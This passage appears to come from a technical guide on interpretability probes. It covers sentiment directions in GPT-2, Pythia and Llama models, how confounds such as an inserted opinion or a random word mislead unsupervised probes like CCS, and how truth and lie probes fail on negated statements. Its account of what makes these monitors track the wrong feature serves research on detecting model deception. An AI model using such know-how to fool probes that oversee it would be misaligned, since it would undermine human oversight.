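The results differ deeper in the model. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", GPT2-small's activations over "fail" and "doubt" scored negative in the first layers and positive a few layers later. "Like" went from positive to negative, so a drift of all scores in one direction can't explain the change.

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples of this kind and compared the negated word's score after the first layer with its score after the tenth. The sign flipped in all 27 with logistic regression, in 96 percent with DAS and k-means, and, in the 2023 version of their paper, in 89 percent with the difference of means and 78 percent with the principal component. The reversal was often partial. The median flip was 107 percent of the original score's size for DAS but only 45 percent for the difference of means.

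So the same direction can track a word's usual associations at one layer and its meaning in context at another. A sentiment probe tested on negated pairs at an early layer will probably fail, but that failure is little evidence about later layers. The 27 examples are also an easier test than the reordered and negated reviews described earlier. They show that a word's score responds to a nearby "never" or "don't", but a probe for the writer's verdict has to combine several such words at the end of the text.

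### Readable features and used features

A probe can read a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model computes a number a from the sentiment of a text, stores a copy b, and bases its output on a alone. A probe that reads b would be perfectly accurate, but changing b would have no effect on the output. To find out whether the model uses what a direction represents, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and see how the output changes. There are three common ways to do this.

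**Patching** starts from a contrast pair of equal length, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves the activations. On a second run of the "terrible" text, the researcher replaces one activation with the one from the "great" text. Directional patching replaces only the part that lies along a chosen direction d of length 1:

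a′ = a − (a · d)d + (b · d)d

Here a is the activation in the run that the researcher changes, and b is the matching activation from the other text. If a · d is −3 and b · d is 4, the new activation has the value 4 along d and is otherwise unchanged. The effect is the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for positive next words such as "great" minus its raw score for negative ones.

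The results for Pythia-1.4b show how often a swap at one layer reversed the model's prediction. The toy reviews used adjectives that were not in the training data. The real texts were 460 pairs of phrases that the model had classified correctly, taken from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of labelled film reviews.

| Direction | Toy reviews reversed | Real review phrases reversed |
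|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximise the effect of this kind of swap. Each figure is the best over all layers, so it is somewhat optimistic. Still, it's impressive that a direction trained on toy sentences reversed more than half of the predictions on real reviews. The ordinary probe directions did much worse on those reviews, although they had sorted words about as well as DAS. DAS's success on real reviews fell to 49 percent with two dimensions and 39 percent with three, which suggests that the extra dimensions fitted details of the toy sentences.

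Patching doesn't show which feature the direction represents. In the toy reviews, the positive words and the writer's verdict always agree, so a direction for either one could pass the patching test.

**Ablation** removes a direction instead of swapping values along it. The simplest version sets the value along d to zero, giving a′ = a − (a · d)d. Tigges and colleagues mostly used mean ablation, which replaces that value with its average over a dataset. They did this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, on SST reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. On longer reviews from IMDb, accuracy fell to 57 percent.

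**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, a′ = a + c·d, while the model generates text. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT2-small the start of an enthusiastic review. As they made c more negative, the continuations gradually became more negative in sentiment and stayed fairly coherent. Steering is the weakest evidence of the three that a model normally uses a direction, because a large c can produce activations that no real text would produce, a concern Tigges and colleagues also raise.

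### Sentiment stored at punctuation

In another toy task, one character loves parties and another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the model should continue with "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues patched the information that later tokens take from earlier positions. Patching it at the words about Jack's preference, with the punctuation held fixed, reduced the logit difference in Pythia-2.8b by 38 percent. The reduction was 37 percent when they patched only the commas and full stops, and 75 percent when they patched every position.

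Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have stored a summary of the preceding clause there. Punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed the statement of preference. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, but with 22 extra tokens it had 1.15 times. On real reviews from SST, ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy from 100 to 82 percent, nearly half the drop from ablating it at every token.

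A probe's result may depend on the token at which it is read. In "I loved it, but the critics hated it", the activation at the comma may summarise the writer's opinion, while the activation at the final full stop may reflect the critics' opinion or a mixture of the two. If a probe fails on such a pair at the full stop, it makes sense to score the activation at the comma as well before concluding that the direction responds only to the last opinion word.

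### The best probe is not the best direction for steering

The patching results in the table suggest that reading a concept and changing it may require different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and data on truthfulness.

A small example shows why a probe's direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ by 1 on average along one axis and not at all along a second. Within each class, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both depend on the length of the review. The difference of means is (1, 0), which has an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe is (1, −0.9), which has an AUROC of 0.95 because subtracting 0.9 times the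 second coordinate removes most of the noise in the first. But adding (1, −0.9) to an activation also moves it almost as far along the second axis, which has nothing to do with sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker built a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The direction corrects strongly for this variation when λ is small and approaches the difference of means when λ is very large. They compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction would look better just because it disrupted the model more.

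For sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.966 to 0.981. In all three models, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference of means than the best probe did. So how well a direction steers may not show whether it reads the right concept, or how accurately it does so.

One of the sentiment results depended on the text that the probe reads. In the main experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24, followed by "Overall, the experience was". With these different texts, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe to the steering prompts instead, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen. A direction near the best probe had steered 76 to 100 percent as strongly as the difference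 of means, but steered only 22 to 54 percent as strongly when the texts matched.

The control changed both the text's length and its ending, so it doesn't show which mattered. My guess is the ending, because a model that has just processed "Overall, the experience was" is about to produce an evaluative word. A direction fitted there could partly represent the next word, which is less likely for one fitted at the end of an ordinary review. Both kinds of probe separated the reviews well, with AUROCs above 0.94, so their accuracy didn't reveal the difference.

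### How much of an emotion direction is sentiment?

If a sentiment direction represents emotion, directions fitted to emotions should contain it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues fitted directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust in two small Qwen2.5 models. Each direction points from the average of the other seven emotions towards that emotion. They also fitted an ordinary sentiment direction, the difference of means between positive and negative texts.

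The eight emotion directions span a seven-dimensional space. To measure how much of the sentiment direction lies in this space, Khan and colleagues projected the sentiment direction onto it and divided the squared length of the projection by the squared length of the original. The result was between 41 and 67 percent, compared with about 1 percent or less for random spaces of the same dimension. Sentiment and emotion therefore overlap a great deal in these models, but a third or more of the sentiment direction lies outside the emotion space.

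Classifiers that saw only the eight emotion scores showed a similar overlap. The gap to classifiers that saw the full activation was much larger for film reviews than for tweets:

| Model and texts | Eight emotion scores | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| 3B, tweets | 90.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| 3B, film reviews | 79.1% | 91.3% |

One plausible reason is that people often tweet about how they feel, while a reviewer can praise a film without expressing any emotion. The gap could instead come from writing style, because the emotion examples were taken from short online comments, which resemble tweets.

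A low cosine similarity between two directions can come from a single dominant axis that has little to do with either concept. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. On film reviews, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the sentiment direction in the smaller model. They then removed the main axis of variation in neutral text, which accounted for over 99 percent of the variance there, and the similarity rose to 0.60. The emotion classifier's accuracy hardly changed (81.9 against 81.8 percent).

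Khan and colleagues' ablation results show why a random control should change the activations as much as the ablation it is compared with. Removing the emotion space reduced accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one, while removing a random space of the same size reduced it by less than 1 point. But in the smaller model, removing the emotion space changed the activations about six times as much as removing the random one. When they removed only enough of the emotion space to match the random change, the extra loss shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On film reviews it was under 0.7 points in both models, and none of those differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

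The same concern applies to *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026). Radwan wrote about 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations in each category, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. Removing this direction lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three models, compared with at most 0.9 for random directions of equal length. Part of that gap may arise just because removing this direction changes the activations more than removing a random one does.

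Radwan also reports that the direction could steer Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma. The failure on Qwen and Gemma is probably due to this particular direction or the way Radwan applied it, since Sadeghi and Becker shifted the next-word predictions of newer Qwen and Gemma models with a difference of means, and Khan and colleagues shifted Qwen's sentiment labels with their emotion-based direction.

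### Four features called sentiment

Radwan's paragraphs describe situations, such as the sun breaking through the clouds after a long day, and include no reviews. The direction still separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama-3-8B. Radwan compares this with 0.828 for a probe trained on labelled reviews, but that baseline is low, since Khan and colleagues' probe reached 0.959 on film reviews in a model with a sixteenth as many parameters. The representations of an event's mood and a reviewer's verdict evidently overlap, and a good sentiment probe uses more than the overlap.

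*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) held the event fixed and changed how it turned out. In one pair, a restaurant moves a reservation and either tells its guests clearly or leaves them waiting. The researchers wrote 221 events in four tones and for four audiences, each with a good and a bad outcome. The average difference between good and bad outcomes pointed almost the same way on new events, with a median cosine of at least 0.95. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared difference within a single pair.

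Some of the remainder is the wording of each event. Some of it is systematic, because Du and colleagues could use it to identify a pair's tone or audience more often than with shuffled labels. A sentiment probe fitted to casual texts may therefore need testing on formal ones. Tone and outcome were also separable in the model's output, where 150 of 152 sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome when Du and colleagues steered Llama towards a different tone.

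The following texts set the four features against each other, which none of these experiments did. A plus sign means that a probe reading only that feature should give a high score, a minus sign means that it should give a low one, and a dash means that the text gives little information about the feature.

| Text | Words | Writer's verdict | Events | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could call this film brilliant or moving. | + | − | – | – |
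| This account of the massacre belongs on every shelf. | − | + | − | – |
| The surgeons looked for cancer and found none. | − | – | + | – |
| The film terrified me. See it tonight. | − | + | – | − |
| She won the election and felt only dread. | mixed | – | + | − |
| I no longer feel any grief, fear or anger. | − | – | – | + |

Each text needs a partner with the signs reversed. For the first text, the partner could be "Nobody could call this film dull or clumsy." Human ratings matter more than usual here because people may disagree about whether the end of grief counts as a positive emotion.

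The 27 negation examples come closest to the first and last rows, but they test single words. The party task is better in one respect, because swapping the two names reverses Jack's feeling without changing which words the text contains. Tigges and colleagues used these texts to find where the model stores the information, but didn't report how the sentiment direction scores them. Scoring them would take little work. Somebody would have to write new pairs to test verdict against events or verdict against emotion.

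Here too, the direction may capture emotional intensity instead of sentiment. When Radwan applied the same method to recordings of brain activity, joy and fear both scored as positive, and the direction separated pleasant from unpleasant videos with an AUROC of only 0.512. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction in language models that marks emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Crossing sentiment with intensity can separate the two features, with "thrilled" and "furious" as the intense words and "content" and "gloomy" as the mild ones.

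## Test unsupervised probes with an inserted opinion

Methods like CCS fit a probe without labels, so nothing specifies which concept the probe should capture. You can test what it captures by giving the training texts a feature unrelated to the right answer. For example, you can insert "Alice thinks it is positive" after a random half of the film reviews and "Alice thinks it is negative" after the rest. You then fit the probe and score it against both the sentiment of the reviews and Alice's opinions. Because the opinions are random, a probe that captures only one of these will match the other about half the time.

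Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, ran several versions of this test. They fitted probes using CCS, the first principal component of the pair differences, and k-means clustering of those differences. Their data were film reviews (IMDb), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and short texts to sort by topic (DBpedia). The models were Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

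### Random words

The simplest version used a meaningless feature. Both texts in each pair contained the same review and a sentence about its sentiment, which ended in "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

In Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews accurately without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent when the words were added. The principal component and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS did so perfectly with many seeds but not with others. Plotting every seed is useful in such a test because the average may not match any probe's accuracy. For example, if half the probes score 100 percent and half score 50, the average is 75.

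These probes use the activation at the last token, which here belongs to the inserted word, so the word was about as easy to detect as possible. The results were similar on BoolQ. They were also similar for T5-11B on both datasets, though its accuracies were lower. But even with the word this easy to detect, the methods didn't always detect it. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the right answer than with the inserted word, and the principal component and k-means still classified the topics well. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected by the word, although some of its CCS probes detected it.

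### Alice's stated opinion

A real dataset is unlikely to contain random words, but it could easily contain opinions. In the next version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, her opinion of it, and the sentence "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately in Chinchilla and predicted the sentiment of the reviews poorly. The CCS results no longer split into two groups, and the problem appeared at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tried. Mentioning the opinion once was enough to cause the problem in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL it took several mentions, so the main experiment on that model stated the opinion five times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even then, some of the CCS probes on that model didn't predict Alice's opinion.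 Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made the model more robust.

These results don't show that the probes detect what Alice believes. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could get the same scores by checking whether the last word of the text repeats the word in Alice's opinion. More repetitions can't rule this out, because every version of her opinion contains that word. A negated opinion would separate the two explanations:

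| Alice's opinion | Last word | Agrees with Alice | Repeats her word |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is positive | positive | yes | yes |
| It is positive | negative | no | no |
| It is anything but positive | positive | no | yes |
| It is anything but positive | negative | yes | no |

The last two rows are conflict cases. You could fit the probe on plain opinions and score it on these.

A third explanation is that the probe detects whether the text ends as expected. If everyone copies Alice's answers, the most probable ending of "I think it is" is the word she used, so the probe's output would also track her answers. To test this, you could introduce Alice as someone who is always wrong, or leave out the sentence about copying.

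### Alice's implied opinion

In another experiment, the prompt showed three examples of Alice choosing between two topics, followed by a new text and her choice, but she never stated an opinion on the new text. In the ordinary version, all three of her example answers were right. In the modified version, she avoided the answer "company" even when it was correct, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gets texts about companies wrong. Half of the new texts were about companies.

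Farquhar and colleagues used only the texts on other topics to choose the sign of each probe. If they had used all the texts, they might have flipped a probe that followed Alice's opinion on companies, and so missed the effect.

With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did well on everything else. The rest gave the right topic, and so did the principal component and k-means in most cases. All three methods had high accuracy in T5-FLAN-XXL. In T5-11B, CCS did badly even with the ordinary prompt, so we can learn little about Alice's influence from that model.

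This experiment is the most interesting because the probe can't succeed by matching a word in a stated opinion. It also has the least evidence, which comes from one method on one model. The prompt is ambiguous because the text to judge has the form "Alice says Choice 2", and if Alice avoids the right answer, it is true that she says the wrong one. A probe that tracks truth could reasonably give either answer.

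Changing the prompt can also change what an unsupervised probe finds, even without an inserted rival feature. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Chinchilla, probe accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved with instructions to take each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not the prompt addressed them to a "Professor Smith". The differences were less systematic in the T5 models. A probe that detected only the knowledge stored in a model shouldn't depend on such instructions, and without labels there is no obvious way to choose among the prompts.

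### Every yes-no feature can minimise the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features share the logical structure of truth, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-no feature of the questions.

**Theorem.** Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Then some probe has a CCS loss of zero and answers every question q with h(q).

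**Proof.** Let the probe output p⁺ = h(q) on the "Yes" half of each pair and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) on the "No" half. Then

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0

because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. CCS answers a question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q). ∎

The function h could give whether a question has more than ten words, or the result of a coin toss for each question. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, only one of which is correct, and all of them have a loss of zero.

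A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. A second theorem covers this case. It starts with any probe and any h, and replaces both outputs p with 1 − p on the questions where the probe's answer differs from h. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 on such a question, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is the square of the smaller output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. With this version, the new probe has the same loss as the old one and gives the answers in h.

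The theorems don't establish which probe training finds. They show that suitable probes exist as functions, but a linear probe can only express a feature that some direction in the activations separates. If there are fewer training texts than dimensions, some direction can usually produce almost any set of answers to the training questions, but most such directions would fail on new questions. The random-word and opinion experiments are therefore needed to show that training does find features other than truth. The theorems do show that a low loss doesn't prove a probe captures truth, so the seed with the lowest loss may not be the one that does.

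### Why normalisation doesn't remove the inserted word

Sam Marks, who wrote *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, had doubted that the "Banana" result was possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same inserted word, so a probe that depends only on this word gives them the same output. If it outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed", its symmetric loss is 1 on every pair, four times the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5, so CCS should not produce such a probe.

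Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the experiments, replied in the forum discussion that the probe reads a combination of two features. It reads the exclusive-or of the inserted word and the appended answer, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The four cases are:

| End of the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
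| negative. Shed | 1 |

For a review with "Banana", p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, so the probe's answer is ½[1 + (1 − 0)] = 1. For one with "Shed", p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so the answer is ½[0 + (1 − 1)] = 0. The outputs add up to 1 in every pair and are fully confident, so the loss is zero. Each output depends on both the inserted word and which half of the pair the probe reads, but the final answer depends only on the inserted word. This is the probe from the proof of the theorem, with h(q) = 1 for "Banana".

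Normalisation doesn't remove this combination. Let a be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The product a·w then stands for the exclusive-or. The product a·s is +1 when the appended answer is right, so the truth of the text is a combination of the same kind. Suppose that the activation is

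x = a·A + w·W + a·w·P + a·s·T

where A, W, P and T are fixed vectors. If w and s are balanced and independent, the average activation is A for the "positive" texts and −A for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages removes a·A and nothing else. The difference between the two halves of a pair is then

x⁺ − x⁻ = 2w·P + 2s·T

The term w·W cancels because both halves contain the same word. If P and T are at right angles, the first principal component of these differences points along the longer one, so it tracks the inserted word if P is longer and the sentiment of the review if T is longer.

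In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, a·w is +1 when the appended answer agrees with Alice. It's easy to see why a language model would compute that, but much harder to see why it would compute the exclusive-or of "positive" and "Banana". Marks found the idea implausible too, but his experiments supported Shah. In one of them, he subtracted the average of the negated statements from each negated statement and did the same for the others, much as CCS does with its two halves. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation, but it could still detect the exclusive-or of negation and another feature.

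A commenter on that post suggested that a model may represent one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present. That alone could explain the "Banana" result. Suppose the word "positive" or "negative" contributes 1.2A or −1.2A to the activation over "Banana" but only 0.8A or −0.8A to the activation over "Shed". Normalisation removes the average contribution and leaves 0.2·a·w·A. If A is ten times as long as T, because the last few words dominate the activation, the leftover is twice as long as T. This explanation doesn't require the model to compute the exclusive-or for any purpose.

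Shah thought instead that the model stores the exclusive-or in a nearly separate direction, and said he had seen this in unpublished plots. Both accounts fit the accuracies. In Marks's example, the exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth principal component onwards, while the basic features appeared in the first and third. Such combinations are therefore probably weak in most data, and become prominent when normalisation removes the stronger features.

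### How much the CCS loss contributes

If CCS finds whatever varies most between the two halves of a pair, a simpler method should find it too. Scott Emmons made this point in May 2023 using Burns and colleagues' published results. Standard methods applied to the pair differences, including the first principal component, reached 97 to 98 percent of CCS's accuracy. Emmons concluded that most of this accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the special loss adds little.

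Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. They found that CCS and the principal component gave the same answer more often than two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. This is rather weak evidence, because two classifiers can also exceed that rate if the same examples are hard for both.

They also describe the principal component as ignoring consistency entirely, which isn't quite right. For a direction θ, the squared difference between the projections of the two halves is

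(θ·x⁺ − θ·x⁻)² = (θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)² − 2(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻)

The first two terms are large when both projections are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term of CCS encourages. The last term adds to the total when the projections have opposite signs, which is roughly what the consistency term encourages. The principal component maximises the sum of all three terms over the pairs, so it combines both criteria.

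It can still fail if the activations vary so much along some direction that the first two terms outweigh the last. Schouten and Bloem found this on Llama-2-7b for three of their nine datasets when they read the activation over the final full stop:

| Dataset | CCS, median over seeds | First principal component | Best of the first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
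| Cities | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |

When they read the activation at the answer word instead, the first component matched CCS on all three datasets. So Emmons's conclusion seems right for activations read at the answer, but the choice of method can matter a lot at other tokens.

Schouten and Bloem propose keeping only the last term, so the method looks for the direction that maximizes the average of −(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻). With this change, accuracy on the three datasets was 93, 99 and 93 percent. The method has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting values. It also ranks all the other directions by how strongly they flip between the two halves, which can reveal a confounding feature that nobody inserted.

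### Sentiment in an unedited dataset

COPA is a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. One of them gives the sentence "The host served dinner to his guests" and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. CCS did little better than guessing on these questions, with a median accuracy of 55 percent and a maximum of 68 over 30 seeds.

When Schouten and Bloem ranked the directions for COPA, two stood out instead of one. They looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that it tracked sentiment. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In all ten of the strongly scored questions they print, the answer with the worse event or action has the higher score. By common sense, that answer is right in three of them, such as "I burnt my dinner" as the reason a smoke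 alarm went off. These three work as conflict cases, because a direction that tracked plausibility would have scored the worse event higher in either these three or the other seven, but not in all ten.

The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. So the model represented which answer was more plausible, but sentiment varied more than plausibility between the two choices.

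The sentiment label comes from reading examples picked for their extreme scores, so it is worth checking on new questions that vary sentiment and plausibility independently. Still, the COPA result is better evidence than "Banana" that the problem occurs in practice, because nobody edited COPA to cause it and a choice between a good and a bad outcome is a natural way to write such questions.

The ranking needs no labels. On the Amazon reviews, one direction clearly stood out and CCS was reliable. On datasets where several directions had similar strengths, CCS depended more on its starting values. If you see two strong directions, you can read the extreme examples for each before deciding which to use. But a single strong direction doesn't show that you have found the right concept, since it could capture Alice's opinion instead.

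### More methods and more natural features

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to methods that don't use probes. Besides testing CCS and the principal component, they asked the model directly, with either no examples or several in the prompt. In one variant, called bootstrapping, the model labels the examples itself and revises the labels over several rounds. They also trained a probe on simple, labeled comparisons of numbers and applied it to harder tasks.

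Their first dataset consisted of school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an extra feature:

| Added feature | Example of the change | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a character | A professor gives the same answer as this solution | accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
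| Punctuation | Exclamation marks replace full stops | accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | accuracy stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model, meaning that the activations vary more with it. This is plausible and fits the formula for the pair differences, where the longer vector determines the result. But they infer the salience from the damage, so the damage can't also confirm it. Testing the explanation would require measuring the lengths of P and T on labelled examples first, then predicting which features will do damage.

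Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer is also evidence, and it is reasonable to trust it if you can't solve the problem yourself. In this dataset the professor was right only half of the time, but no single prompt contained that information. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model using evidence sensibly.

The other two datasets had competing features that nobody inserted. One was the set of politicians' statements mentioned earlier, where nearly every method tracked political leaning even when the prompt was about truth. When the prompt was about leaning, all of them correctly tracked it. The methods that failed included the probe trained on labelled number comparisons, so training with labels doesn't always prevent the problem. An alternative explanation is that a fairly small model often lacks the information to determine whether a politician's claim is true, while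 the wording reveals the leaning.

That explanation doesn't work for the comments from news sites. There, the model had to judge either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit, and both are visible in the text. Yet when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. For unsupervised probes, the researchers picked the sign with the higher AUROC, which can only make the results look better.

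In a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues describe using the methods to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The unsupervised methods did badly even on balanced training data, partly because of other natural confounding features, such as the length of the answer. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was the probe trained on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

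Normalisation is one reason to expect trouble with unbalanced data. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "True" text is right and every "False" text is wrong, so subtracting each group's average removes truth along with the appended word. As expected, CCS and the principal component got much worse on the maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong, although the same argument applies. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

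They also mixed the maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident predictions for the maths and uncertain ones for the politics. CCS instead separated the maths from the politics. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct, and someone who didn't know the statements were opinions could easily mistake this for knowledge.

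### Ensembles and easy labels

If truth is represented but isn't the most salient feature, it may still be among the first few directions, as on COPA, where it was second. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or principal components, and tried two ways to weight them.

The first uses no labels. It adds the directions one at a time and reverses the sign of any direction that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This keeps the directions from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't favour truth. If many directions partly track Alice's opinion, the ensemble will too.

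The other uses labels from the easy number comparisons. A direction's weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

where the AUROC is its score on the easy task. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets e³, or about 20 times, the weight of one with 0.6. In principle this solves the problem that the theorem raises, because the labels distinguish truth from the other features that minimise the loss. A direction that reads political leaning should do no better than chance on statements about which number is larger.

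Only the ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning on the politicians' statements. On the news comments, they still followed toxicity. This may be partly because the easy labels concern the truth of arithmetic statements, while the task is to judge whether a comment is sexually explicit. A direction that ranks numbers correctly won't necessarily respond to whether a claim about a comment is true.

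Canavan and colleagues also trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss for the hard task and an ordinary labelled loss for the easy one. This probe and the ensembles sometimes beat the older methods but were not reliable on any of the challenges. When a professor's opinion was present, rescaling the directions to equal variance made the ensembles worse, and normalising clusters of similar texts separately didn't help appreciably.

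Easy labels have another weakness, which follows from the formula for x. They can rule out a direction only if its feature varies in the easy data and conflicts with truth there. The number comparisons contain no professors, so a direction that reads "correct, or endorsed by a professor" would score perfectly on them. Adding a professor's opinion to the easy examples, right in half of them and wrong in the rest, would give such a direction a lower weight, but someone would already have to have guessed the confounding feature.

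## Test truth, lie and harm probes where two features conflict

Negation was one of the first features researchers suspected truth probes might capture instead of truth. It is convenient to test because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and keeps nearly all of its words.

### Polarity

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt some earlier truth probes on LLaMA-30B and tested them this way. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, describes the probes as small neural networks that read the activation over the last token of a statement. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and few of them contained a negation. The probes generally did well on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements about science and about companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested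 probes from three layers on both sets of negations, and five of the six results were worse than chance.

A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same score. If it got 80 percent of the original statements right, it would get only 20 percent of the negated ones right. Below-chance results on negated statements therefore suggest that the probes track something like whether the two halves of a statement belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association".

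Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements, all about companies, to the training data, along with the original version of every test statement. The new probes still did poorly on negated statements about science, perhaps partly because negations made up only about 3 percent of the training data. CCS also failed. It reached a low loss on pairs of a statement and its negation, but its accuracy was only between 50 and 57 percent.

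Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. As Jayabahu summarises it, a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with a second one that depends on polarity, and adding negated statements separates the two. The earlier formula for combined features shows how this can work. With t for truth and c for polarity, the activation was

x = t·u + t·c·w

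The difference of means points along u + w for affirmative statements and along u − w for negated ones, where u is the general truth direction and w is the part whose sign flips with negation. Adding these two directions leaves only u, and subtracting them leaves only w.

The formula also fits a result Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B. They compared the direction that separates true from false statements about cities with the direction that does so for the negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and the same later still. The dot product of u + w and u − w is |u|² − |w|², so this pattern would appear if w is longer than u at first and u, the general truth direction, grows from layer to layer. A probe trained on affirmative statements could then fail on negated ones at one layer and pass at another. Depth alone can't explain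 these failures, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at late layers of a larger model.

### Likelihood

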